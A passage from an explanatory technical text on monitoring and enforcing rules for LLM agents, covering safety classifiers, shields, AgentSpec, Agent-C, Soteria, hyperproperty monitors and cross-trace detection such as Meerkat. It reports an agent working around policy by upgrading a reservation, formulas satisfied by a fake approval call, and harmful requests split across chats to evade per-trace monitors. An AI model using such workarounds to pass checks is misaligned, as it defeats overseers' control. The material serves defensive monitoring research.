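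The classifier for Anthropic's coding agent shows the trade-off in a real product. Its first stage is a quick filter that flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecks only the flagged actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real tool calls. But on 52 real overeager actions, Anthropic found that the share of misses rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. If one action in 10,000 were overeager, about 2% of the classifier's alarms would be correct.

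In this product, a false alarm usually just makes the agent try another way, so 49 false alarms for each correct one may be acceptable. That would be too many if every alarm suspended a customer's account or went to a member of staff.

A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the million-action example, sending every alarm to an independent monitor with the same error rates would leave about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Two language models that read the same text are unlikely to be that independent, though a database query might be.

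People are not a dependable second check either. In a study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer may become similarly inattentive when 99% of the alarms are false.

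## Blocking, correcting and predicting violations

When the agent tries to cancel reservation B without a check, the airline wants B to stay booked, not just a prompt report of the violation. Preventing the cancellation requires an enforcer, a component that receives each action before it takes effect and decides what happens to it. How much an enforcer can achieve depends on what it may do with an action and how far ahead it looks.

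### Halting a run

The simplest enforcer can only let an action through or end the run. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that an enforcer with this one power can enforce only safety properties, the rules whose violations all happen at an identifiable and irreparable point. The argument is short:

1. The enforcer should stop every run that would break the rule and leave every compliant run alone.
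2. It decides from the run so far and the proposed next action. If it stops one run at that point, it stops every run that begins in the same way.
3. None of those runs may comply with the rule, or the enforcer would have stopped a compliant run.
4. Every violation therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

The enforcer can uphold R1 and R2 by ending the chat when the agent proposes an unchecked cancellation or a refund that would take the day's total past $1,000. It cannot uphold R3 this way, because halting the agent after a complaint leaves the complaint unanswered.

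Stopping an agent cannot enforce some safety properties either. One example is "Answer every complaint within 48 hours", because the deadline still passes after the agent has stopped. Halting must also be harmless in itself, which it usually is in a chat but not on a motorway. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on traffic offences, one of which is stopping in the fast lane.

### Holding back and adding actions

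*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies enforcers that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. If the agent proposes to cancel B without checking whether any flight has been flown, such an enforcer can insert the check. It then passes the cancellation on if no flight has been flown, and drops it otherwise. A customer entitled to the cancellation gets it, whereas a halting enforcer would have ended the chat.

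Editing can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose a written confirmation must eventually follow every refund. The enforcer can hold the refund until the agent has written the confirmation and then release both, so either both go out or neither does. This works only if the agent continues without the refund's result. A language model normally waits for a tool's result before its next step, so the enforcer would have to invent a result or let the run stall.

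No monitor can ever reach a verdict on R3, but an enforcer can guarantee it by sending its own answer whenever a complaint has been open for a day. The enforcer doesn't need to know whether the agent would have answered eventually, because an extra answer violates no constraint. An automatic "we have received your complaint" would satisfy the formula if the labelling function counts it as an answer, even though the customer might not consider it one.

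### Steps that are allowed but lead nowhere

An enforcer that tests each action against each rule can still let the agent reach a point where every possible next action breaks a rule. Suppose the airline adds a rule that the action right after a cancellation must be a refund of the full amount due. The day's refunds stand at $700, and a customer wants to cancel a reservation worth $400. The agent makes the check and cancels, which breaks no rule. But a $400 refund would then take the day's total to $1,100, over the daily limit, and any other action would break the new rule.

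A monitor that checked both rules together and could do the arithmetic would detect this in time. With the cancellation added to the trace, no continuation can satisfy both rules, so the verdict is already "violated" and the enforcer can refuse the cancellation.

That is no longer enough when the outcome depends on something the agent doesn't control. Suppose the total stands at $600, and the booking system shows the amount due only after the cancellation. The amount is $300, or $500 if the customer had paid for seats. The agent can still comply if the amount is $300, so the monitor's verdict on the cancellation is "not yet settled". But if the amount is $500, the agent can't avoid a violation.

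Shields address this problem. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced them in *Shield Synthesis* as components that correct a system's outputs, as little as possible, to keep it within its safety rules. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built them for agents that learn by trial and error. A shield needs a model of the environment that lists, for every state and action, all the states that could follow. Software then computes the states from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the environment does:

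W₀ = all states that break no rule

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ where at least one action leads only to states in Wᵢ

The computation repeats the second line until the set stops shrinking. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in the final set. In the example, the first round removes the state "cancelled, $500 due, $600 already paid", because every action there breaks a rule. The state before the cancellation stays in the set, since the agent can still hand the customer to a colleague, but the shield no longer permits the cancellation. The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions in advance, or wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it isn't permitted.

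One drawback is that the shield guards against the worst case, so it blocks the cancellation even if only one reservation in fifty includes paid seats. Another is that it relies on a complete model of the environment. If the model omits the $500 case, the shield lets the agent into the trap. A complete model of a public chat would have to cover anything customers might write, so shields fit best where the state is small and well known, such as a running total of refunds.

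### AgentSpec: stop, ask, replace or reconsider

Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, conditions and a response, and the available responses include both halting and editing. "Stop" ends the run. "User inspection" holds the action until a person approves it. The system can also insert an action the developer defined in advance. With "self-examination", the system withholds the action, tells the language model which rule it would have broken and has it plan another.

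Wang and colleagues tried these responses on three kinds of agent. The first controlled a simulated household robot and received ten categories of dangerous instructions, such as to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category without AgentSpec, and none in any category with it. An enforcer that blocked every action would also achieve this, so performance on harmless instructions matters just as much. The robot completed 58.62% of the harmless instructions without AgentSpec and 54.26% with it.

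The researchers wrote the rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks, so the test was not a hard one. One rule, which permits pouring only onto a list of approved objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. The test did not measure how the robot would handle a hazard that nobody had described.

The second agent wrote and ran computer programs. It received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those attempts (79%). The rate rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Acting as the user, the researchers then approved 58 of the flagged programs as harmless, so about one in six alarms was unnecessary.

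The third was a self-driving system, tested in eight situations in which it had broken traffic law or got stuck. The rules prevented these problems in every run by adjusting how the car drove rather than blocking its actions. For instance, when another vehicle comes within ten metres, one rule resets the distances the car must keep when following, yielding and overtaking. A rule written by a language model for the same purpose made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. Both rules avoided collisions in the tests, but passengers would notice the abrupt stops.

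Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds, while an average run lasted 10 to 25 seconds. Responding to a violation is slower if it involves waiting for a person or another call to a language model.

### Agent-C: try again until the call complies

Agent-C intervenes while the model is still producing its next tool call. In outline:

1. The model proposes a call, such as cancelling B.
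2. Agent-C looks up any stored facts that the rules refer to.
3. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into one logical formula.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, determines whether any continuation of the trace would comply.
5. If one exists, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

When the model's weights are public, Agent-C can rewind to the point where the call began and steer the model away from the same choice. Commercial models do not allow this, so Agent-C sends them the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, it gives up on the call and puts an error message in the model's context. When the agent tries to finish, the solver checks whether the run may end there. For example, an agent that must close a file it has opened cannot reach the "safe" ending until it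 closes the file. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run with a safe ending complies with the formulas. The proof does not cover runs that end in the error state, which is for agents that stop before meeting their obligations.

Step 4 checks whether *some* continuation complies, even if that continuation depends on future tool results turning out well. Such a check would therefore permit the cancellation with the uncertain refund, which a shield would block.

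In tests on τ-bench, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting figure for Claude is an average over quite different groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Number | Claude alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary customers | 115 | 93.0% | 100% |
| Airline, ordinary customers | 50 | 70.0% | 100% |
| Shop, customers seeking something forbidden | 17 | 23.5% | 100% |
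| Airline, customers seeking something forbidden | 17 | 47.1% | 100% |

Enforcement did not make the agents less useful. Kamath and colleagues measure utility by the safe success rate, which counts a task as done only if the agent also complied. For Claude with ordinary customers, this rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in the shop and from 42.0% to 43.5% in the airline. Weaker models gained far more. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 11.3% to 42.1% in the shop. Part of that gain came from the ability to rewind, since the same model reached only 36.5% when Agent-C had to send the prompt again. Runs with the larger Qwen3-32B took 44% longer with Agent-C.

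### Soteria: verify the plan, then watch the agent

Regeneration fixes one call at a time. Soteria, from He and colleagues, starts with a plan so that the agent has a route to the end of its task before it acts. A language model writes the plan as a small program made of states, each of which specifies which tool to call next and on what condition. For a cancellation, the plan might look up the reservation, run the flown-status check, calculate the time since booking, and then branch to "cancel" or "not permitted".

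A program verifier examines the plan before the agent makes any call. It has to establish three things:

- Every call meets the tool's stated preconditions.
- The plan cannot get stuck, because some branch is open in every state.
- Every path through the plan complies with every rule.

If a check fails, the language model gets a description of the error and may try again, up to eight times. The verifier checks the plan against every result that the tools' descriptions allow, so a verified plan gives some of the protection of a shield. For example, the verifier would reject a plan that cancels before establishing whether the refund fits the budget, provided that the tool's description allows both refund amounts and the rules include the cap. The guarantee also assumes that the tools behave as described, and plans may not contain loops.

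The agent sees a list of the plan's remaining steps but may deviate from it, so a monitor also checks every call. If the agent tries to cancel without first checking the flown status, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message with the rule and the call the agent must make first. At the end of the task, the monitor also checks for unfinished obligations, such as reading a file back after writing it. A strict mode for high-stakes work limits the agent to the steps in the plan.

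He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for the airline, 114 for the shop, and 43 that involve files, documents and a command line. Soteria's conformance was 100% throughout, while the best result for any rival method was 93.0%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the safe success rate rose from 52.0% without a guardrail to 88.0% with Soteria on the airline tasks, and from 46.5% to 90.4% on the shop tasks.

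Part of that improvement has little to do with violations. In the shop, Opus without guardrails often did all the necessary research but then did not act. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it handed the customer to a human. The plan specified which change to make and when.

The gains varied. On the file and document tasks, Opus completed 30.2% without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria, although its *safe* success rate rose from 11.6%. When the airline tests of the small model GPT-5.4-mini were repeated with five runs and fewer planning attempts, Soteria scored 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference too small to show which is better. Soteria also costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan at every turn. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without guardrails. On the file and document tasks, which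 need only one plan, Soteria was cheaper.

It is hard to say how much the verified plan contributes. He and colleagues added the parts of Soteria one by one, in the airline domain:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| With verification | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
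| With reusable sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| With the monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

The largest improvement is in the last row, which adds the monitor. No configuration had the monitor without a plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents needed the plan to recover from a block.

### Which rules the 100% refers to

Both perfect scores follow from the design. Soteria, for instance, enforces the same 98 formulas used to measure its conformance, so a score below 100% would have meant a bug. The informative results are how often the other agents violated the formulas and how many tasks the enforced agents still completed.

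The choice of formulas also affects the comparison. Under Soteria's strict formula for R1, an unguarded agent that relied on a lookup counts as a violator. AgentSpec fell short of 100% although it received translations of the same formulas, presumably because the translation lost some of their content or because some of it concerned later obligations that blocking a call cannot enforce.

An agent may satisfy a monitor's formula and still violate the policy. In one run, a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. He and colleagues describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. Soteria's monitor would have stopped this run because the agent had not checked flown status, not because of the upgrade. Its eligibility formula is satisfied if an earlier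 lookup shows a business-class cabin, so an agent could satisfy that formula by upgrading the reservation and looking it up again before cancelling.

Agent-C's score has similar limits, partly because its gift-card formula is loose. The researchers also gave the agent an extra tool to record the customer's explicit approval in the trace where the policy requires it. If the agent calls that tool when the customer has not agreed, the formula for the approval requirement still holds.

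### The verifier tax

The results for Agent-C and Soteria suggest that enforcement can make agents more useful. Sah and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 2,970 runs on τ-bench. They tested three designs using two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest design, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model acted as planner, actor and verifier, and the verifier could reject the actor's proposals and explain why. The third also gave the verifier the policy's procedural rules. After three rejections in a row, the system executed the last proposal anyway.

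The safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of design, model and domain. The extra roles multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "verifier tax". After a block or an error, agents completed the task in about 21% of cases for GPT-OSS-20B in the airline domain and, by one measure, in almost none in the shop domain. Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers are good at finding violations but agents cannot find a compliant alternative.

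The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because safe success was just as low without a verifier, at 0.0% to 2.6%. The verifier therefore did not cause the low rates, and in the airline it raised GLM-4-9B's safe success from 0.7% to about 5%. The 21% recovery rate is also close to the 21.3% success rate of runs that had no block or error. Runs in which the verifier rejected something, but no tool returned an error, succeeded 18.7% of the time. A rejection therefore made little difference to agents that failed about four times out of five anyway. For the shop, one passage bases the "near 0" recovery rate on three cases, and a second measure of recovery gives about 17% for GPT-OSS-20B.

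The paper also describes the verifier's effectiveness in two ways. According to the abstract, it intercepts up to 94% of non-compliant *actions*, but the introduction and conclusion refer to 94% of *episodes*, meaning whole runs. These measures can differ because an agent that makes the same non-compliant proposal three times and then has it executed adds three interceptions to the first count, even though the violation still happens. However, only 28 runs reached the three-rejection limit, and treating them as failures changed the results by one run.

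A larger problem is that the verifier and the final audit applied different criteria. Most of the violations the audit found in GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs were integrity leaks, such as the lookup of the invented customer "John Doe". But the verifier's instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so it had to approve that lookup.

Each of the three studies counts violations by its own rules, so only the two figures within the same row of the table are comparable.

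| Study | Model and domain | Checker | Safe success without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, shop | The same model, with policy rules | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Sah and colleagues | GLM-4-9B, airline | The same model, with policy rules | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, shop | DynaGuard, a language-model judge | 25.5% | 9.6% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, shop | Agent-C's formulas | 11.3% | 42.1% |
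| He and colleagues | Opus 4.6, shop | NeMo, with a language-model judge | 46.5% | 38.6% |
| He and colleagues | Opus 4.6, shop | Soteria's plan and formulas | 46.5% | 90.4% |

The kind of checker seems to matter more than the size of the agent, which does not explain the pattern. Qwen3-8B is smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models, yet its safe success rate nearly quadrupled under Agent-C, which uses no plan. Language models that judged each action helped little here or lowered the safe success rate, whereas exact formulas combined with another attempt or a plan raised it. A formula gives the same answer every time, and a block that names the missing step gives even a weak agent something to do next.

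Exact formulas are not enough on their own, though. In He and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec also lowered Opus's safe success rate in the shop from 46.5% to 37.7%. The agent needs a way to continue after an action is blocked, and the evidence does not yet show whether a verified plan helps it do so better than a clear error message.

### Looking a few steps ahead

All these systems act when the violation is the next step or once they can prove that it is unavoidable, while a predictive monitor acts when a violation is merely likely. Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC, their monitor based on formula progression, with a predictor that estimates the risk of future violations, using techniques such as sampling. They also added an intervenor that can change the agent's next input or replace its output.

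The monitor samples several possible continuations of the history so far and checks each one against the rule. The share that breaks the rule is the estimated risk. If four of ten continuations contain an unchecked cancellation, the estimate is 40%. The method suits black-box systems because it only needs to query the model. Alamdari and colleagues report that prediction and intervention significantly reduced violations by language-model agents while largely preserving their performance.

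Such an estimate depends on the sampled continuations resembling what the agent will really do, which is plausible if they come from the same model with the same settings. The predictor also needs simulated responses from the customer and the tools, because it cannot really cancel B to see what happens next. Rare violations are easy to miss. Ten samples contain no violation 35% of the time if the true risk is 10%, and 90% of the time if it is 1%. If each of the ten samples covered the next three steps, prediction would also take about 30 extra model calls before every action, far more than the verifier tax.

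A horizon of that length would be enough to detect the trap in which a cancellation leaves no room for the refund. It would be too short to show that a generous $900 refund at 9 a.m. will leave the agent unable to pay what it owes a customer at 4 p.m. A shield with a good model can account for the later payment because its computation has no fixed horizon.

### Learning the agent's habits

Instead of sampling afresh at every step, a monitor can learn from past runs. The group behind AgentSpec took this approach in ProbGuard (2026), which it had first called Pro2Guard. As He and colleagues describe it, ProbGuard predicts violations with a learned Markov chain. This is a model with a limited number of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. The risk h(s) of eventually reaching a violation from state s follows from the risks of the states that come next:

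h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · h(s′)

Here h is 1 for a violation and 0 for a run that can no longer break the rule.

Suppose the airline's logs show that after a request to cancel, the agent runs the flown-status check straight away 80% of the time and only looks up the reservation 20% of the time. After a mere lookup, it still makes the check in 70% of cases and cancels without one in 30%. The risk after a lookup is then 0.3, and the risk at the time of the request is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. An operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor intervenes when the risk exceeds it. For 1,000 requests:

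| When the enforcer intervenes | Interventions | Violations prevented | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the request (threshold 5%) | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
| After a lookup without a check (threshold 25%) | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| At the unchecked cancellation itself | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Earlier warnings produce more false alarms, even with the perfectly accurate model in this example. If the enforcer intervenes at an estimated risk of 6%, 94% of its interventions are unnecessary. For R1, the airline gains nothing from an early warning, because the enforcer can block the cancellation at the last moment and ask for the check. Prediction is worth the false alarms when blocking at the last moment would be too late, as with a car approaching a junction, or when the agent is about to enter a state from which every path leads to a violation.

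The effect of unnecessary interventions depends on their type. A reminder to run the check uses a few tokens, so 140 of them may not matter, but transferring 140 customers to a human colleague would defeat the purpose of the agent.

The chain also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. Language-model agents may not meet this assumption, because their next step can depend on the entire conversation. For example, an agent that has just looked up a reservation might be much more likely to skip the check if the customer has already complained twice about delays. Adding the number of complaints to the state would fix this case, but every addition multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer past runs for estimating each probability.

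The probabilities also describe only the agent that produced the logs, so they may be out of date as soon as the airline's supplier updates the model. A chain estimated from simple counts assigns zero risk to anything that has never happened, but the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3% even after 1,000 runs without one.

Finally, a successful intervention leaves no evidence of whether it was necessary. If the monitor warns the agent after a lookup and the agent then makes the check, the log is the same whether or not the agent would have skipped the check without the warning. The airline can estimate the false-alarm rate by withholding the warning in a random sample of cases and counting the attempted violations. This is safe for R1 as long as an enforcer still checks every call to the cancellation tool. A similar test on a car approaching a junction should be run in a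 simulator.

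## Violations that only show when runs are compared

A single chat can never break R4, "Customers with identical claims get identical offers". If one customer gets a $300 offer and another with the same claim gets none, only a comparison of the two chats shows the violation.

### Rules about sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system by the set of all runs it could produce. A rule such as R1 accepts or rejects each run separately, and a system complies if all its runs do. A *hyperproperty* accepts or rejects the whole set. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, one for each system that the rule allows. Writing π and π′ for any two chats, R4 is:

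∀π ∀π′: claim(π) = claim(π′) → offer(π) = offer(π′)

No test on single chats can replace this formula. A system that can only produce the $300 chat complies with R4, and so does a system that can only produce the chat without an offer. The test would have to accept both chats, so it would also accept a system that can produce both, even though that system breaks R4. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) therefore extends linear temporal logic with the quantifiers "for every run" (∀π) and "there is a run" (∃π), so that one formula can refer to several runs.

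Two chats can be enough to prove that the agent breaks R4, and no later chat can undo that. No finite number of chats can prove that the agent keeps R4, because the next customer may repeat an old claim and get a different offer. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule *k-safety* if every violation shows in at most k unfinished runs, so R4 is 2-safety. Their example for larger k is a system that must never reveal, across all its runs, all k shares of a split secret. For other hyperproperties, such as a limit on the mean response time over all runs, even a violation can't be proved, for the same reason that it can't be for a cap on the long-run average refund.

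### Leaks that no single run reveals

Confidentiality rules often have the same form as R4. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the free slots are the same, but the meeting is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine by itself, but together they suggest that the offer depends on why the user is busy, so a colleague could learn something about the reason from it.

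Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of such a rule. Each run complies on its own, so any alarm about it would be false, however capable the monitor is.

They also had nine language models judge the assistant's actions one at a time, in ten scenarios repeated three times each. Eight models never blocked anything. The ninth blocked an action in 3 of the 30 trials with a leak and in 1 of 30 without one. When the models saw both runs in a pair, eight flagged all 30 pairs and one flagged 17. None of the six published guardrail designs that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

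Asking a model to imagine the second run does not help. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested monitors on an assistant that serves several customers and might reveal one customer's data to another. The leaked values looked just like legitimate ones. The score averages the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean runs approved, so guessing yields 50%.

| What the monitor had | Mean score |
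|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, with instructions to imagine a second and compare | 50.4% |
| A real second run, with no rule for comparing | 65.8% |
| A real second run and a rule for comparing | 90.0% |

The real second run repeated the request after the other customer's data had changed. Some leaks arouse suspicion in a single run, for example if the assistant gives a blood group as someone's delivery address.

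A language model might randomly offer slot 10 today and slot 11 tomorrow with the same calendar, so one differing pair does not prove a leak. The monitor has to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each offer occurs. Xu shows that the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the size of the difference to be detected. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points therefore takes about four times as many runs as detecting one of 10.

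Comparing runs also requires deciding which differences matter. In Xu's tests, monitors that compared only the requested piece of data caught 99.7% of leaks there but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors told to compare everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but flagged 75.7% of clean runs. Pandey and colleagues also had a false alarm when they audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant. Their analysis showed a statistically significant leak because the software had counted a word that happened to differ, but the raw outputs showed that the model had offered the same slots in both versions. After correcting the error, they found no leaks in 80 runs.

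In this case, preventing the violation is easier than detecting it. If the assistant receives only the free and busy times, its offers cannot depend on the reasons.

### "For every run there is another run"

A weaker confidentiality rule leaves room for randomness. It lets the agent's behaviour vary, as long as everything an outsider sees could also have happened with a different secret. Suppose the airline's fraud team can flag a customer, or remove the flag, at any step of a chat. Customers must not be able to work out from the messages whether they are flagged. One way to write this is:

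*For every run there is another run with the same visible messages, in which the flag is on exactly when it is off in the first.*

In symbols, this is ∀π ∃π′ □F, where F compares the two runs at the same step and requires the same message and the opposite flag. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, proved exactly when a black-box monitor cannot settle a rule of this form. Let a "state" be everything the labels record about one step. The rule is non-monitorable if and only if F meets two conditions:

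- F is *non-reflexive*, meaning that at least one state does not match itself. A run that passes through this state cannot be its own partner.
- F is *serial*, meaning that every state has some state that matches it. One run alone can therefore never rule out a partner.

The fraud rule meets both. No state has the opposite flag to itself, and for any message with the flag on, the same message with the flag off is conceivable. The proof shows that whatever the monitor has seen, the rule could still turn out either way:

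1. Take any finite collection of unfinished runs, and extend the shorter ones until all have the same length.
2. Perhaps the system can produce every conceivable run. Because F is serial, any run then has a partner, which one can construct by choosing a matching state at each step. The system keeps the rule.
3. Perhaps instead every run of the system begins like one of the observed runs and then passes through the same state v, which does not match itself. At that step no run matches any other, so the system breaks the rule.
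4. Both systems fit the observations. The same argument applies after any further observations, so the monitor never reaches a verdict.

In the airline's case, the third step describes a system where the fraud team flags every customer at the same point in the chat.

Both conditions are necessary. If every state matched itself, each run could be its own partner and the rule would always hold. If some state had no match, a single run that reached it would prove a violation. Here the missing partner might be a chat that the monitor has never seen, whereas for R3 the missing answer might still come later in the same chat.

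### Consulting a model of the system

The proof treats every conceivable run as possible, as black-box monitoring must. Suppose the airline knows that its software displays "Your request needs further review" only while a customer is flagged. One chat containing that sentence then proves a violation, because no chat with the flag off at that step can match it. This is gray-box monitoring, and the fact about the sentence serves as the approximate model of the system.

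Stucki and colleagues applied the idea to data minimisation, the principle in EU law that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. In one example, a program calculates a road toll from the hours at which a car passes three stations and the number of passengers. The rate is 90 by day and 70 at night, with 20% off for more than two passengers. Under their rule, any two different values of an input must give different fees for at least one choice of the other inputs. Hours 20 and 2 are both at night, so swapping one for the other never changes the fee, and an operator who records the exact hour collects too much.

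A black-box monitor cannot establish this from a log of trips if the inputs have unlimited possible values, because some combination it has not seen might produce different fees. The researchers' prototype, minion, also reads the program's source code. It derives a formula for the fee and uses a solver to check whether any values of the other inputs would make the fees for hours 20 and 2 differ. On a log whose first two trips began at those hours, minion reported the violation after the second trip.

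The researchers tested minion on four small programs, with sets of 100 records. On random records, it found a violation in every program within about half a second, after spending 2 to 31 seconds analysing the code. On records that already contained no more detail than necessary, it returned "inconclusive" and took longer (30 or 51 seconds for the three-station toll, depending on the settings). Stucki and colleagues proved that no finite log can show that a program with unlimited inputs satisfies the rule, even with knowledge of the program, so a better prototype would not change the answer for such programs.

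The verdicts also depend on the model. If the model includes runs that the real system cannot produce, the monitor may accept one of them as a partner and miss a violation. If the model leaves out real runs, the monitor may report a violation that never happened. In the fraud example, this would happen if the airline had begun showing the "further review" sentence to some unflagged customers without updating the model. Loops can also cause minion to miss violations if it follows them for too few rounds, unless a programmer supplies a formula that describes the loop.

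Nobody can extract such a formula from a large language model. The airline could still apply the method to the ordinary software around its agent, such as a program that calculates refunds.

### Storing and matching decisions

Checking R4 does not require a model of the agent, but the monitor has to store earlier decisions. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors for rules of the form "if two inputs differ by at most ε, the outputs may differ by at most δ". R4 is the case where both ε and δ are zero. After each decision, the monitor searches all earlier ones for any with a similar input but a dissimilar output, and lists them for a person to examine.

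Gupta and colleagues treat the whole stream of decisions as one long run, which makes the rule an ordinary safety property, since a conflict in the log stays there whatever happens next. R4 therefore needs a comparison between runs only if the airline counts each chat as a run, rather than the whole year's log. Combining runs does not help with the scheduling assistant, though, because its log may never contain the same calendar with a different reason for being busy.

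The search takes longer as the log grows. The researchers tested their monitors on up to 10.5 million decisions and reported delays from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision for large image classifiers. The airline's task could be much easier, because if membership tier, party size and the reason for the complaint define a claim, the monitor needs only a table with the first offer for each combination.

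The choice of fields determines which claims count as identical. If the table omits the length of a delay, a 20-minute delay matches a nine-hour one. If it records the exact minute, hardly any two claims match. Comparing similar claims instead of identical ones causes problems at thresholds. If the airline pays compensation for delays of three hours or more, delays of 179 and 181 minutes are similar but should lead to different offers.

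Other monitors compare groups instead of individuals. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool that can check, for example, whether two groups receive a favourable decision at nearly the same rate:

|P(favourable | group 1) − P(favourable | group 2)| ≤ ε

They applied it to the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025, which EU law requires the company to report. Software made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content the share often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages may be responsible.

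A group monitor can discard individual decisions and keep only counts, but it may miss violations of R4. If the agent offered $300 to a random half of each group, the rates would be equal even though customers with identical claims got different offers. The observed rates are also only estimates, so Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, attach error bounds to them, assuming that the system behaves like a Markov chain. Some of these bounds hold at all times simultaneously, which matters for a monitor that checks after every decision because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

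Group monitoring also requires data on who belongs to which group. To check for ethnic bias, an airline would have to hold ethnicity data that it has no other reason to collect, which conflicts with data minimisation.

### One task, several agents

Suppose the airline splits cancellations among three agents, one that checks reservations, one that cancels them and one that pays refunds. A monitor that reads only the second agent's trace reports every cancellation as a breach of R1, because that trace contains no checks. R1 is still a property of a single run, not a hyperproperty, but the system has recorded that run in three pieces. The monitor can check R1 once someone merges the pieces in the right order. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system that tracks dependencies between different agents' actions while the agents work.

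Running totals also need to be merged across agents. Pandey and colleagues tested a calendar agent whose individual disclosures were all permitted, but in 22 of 60 runs it revealed more in total than the user had agreed to. A guard that checked the purpose of each action made little difference, with 20 failures in 60 runs, while one that kept a running total prevented them all. If three agents each kept their own total, they could still exceed the limit together, as with shared budgets.

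Some rules can be easier to monitor when the number of agents is fixed. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) considers a fixed set of locations, each with its own trace, and constructs monitors for some rules that combine "for every" with "there is". Suppose each of the three agents keeps a copy of the day's refund total, and every copy must always agree with at least one other. As soon as one copy differs from both others, the violation is certain, because no fourth agent can join with a matching copy.

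Violations are hardest to detect when nobody knows which traces belong together. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues describe someone who asks a model, in separate conversations, for a script that encrypts files, a web page that demands a bitcoin payment, and instructions for recovering the files. Each request could be legitimate, but the outputs together make ransomware.

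Meerkat groups similar traces and has a language model search the groups for sets that jointly break a rule written in plain English. In one test, the researchers hid the six parts of a harmful task among harmless traces, for a total of up to about 600. They measured average precision, which is 1 if all the harmful traces rank above all the harmless ones. In the largest biology cases, a monitor that judged each trace separately scored close to 0, while Meerkat scored 0.142, which is still poor. Every method did worse as the number of harmless traces increased. On one hard case, Meerkat ranked the traces better than chance in 10% of attempts, and in 50% when it used 13 times as many reasoning tokens.

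All of this assumes one organisation holds all the traces. If someone spreads the requests over several companies' models, each company has only part of the evidence.

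## Which differences between planners behaviour can and cannot show

A monitor needs only a trace and a rule to detect a violation. To predict what an agent will do next month, the airline also needs to know something about the planner that produced the traces, but very different planners can produce the same traces.

Two planners P and Q are *observationally equivalent* on a set of situations S if P(s) = Q(s) for every s in S, meaning that they take the same actions in each situation or, if they act partly at random, take each action with the same probability. Planners that are equivalent on last year's orders may still act differently on tomorrow's. Equivalence also depends on what the log records. Two planners that make the same tool calls but write different messages are equivalent if the log records only the calls.

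### A ban or a price

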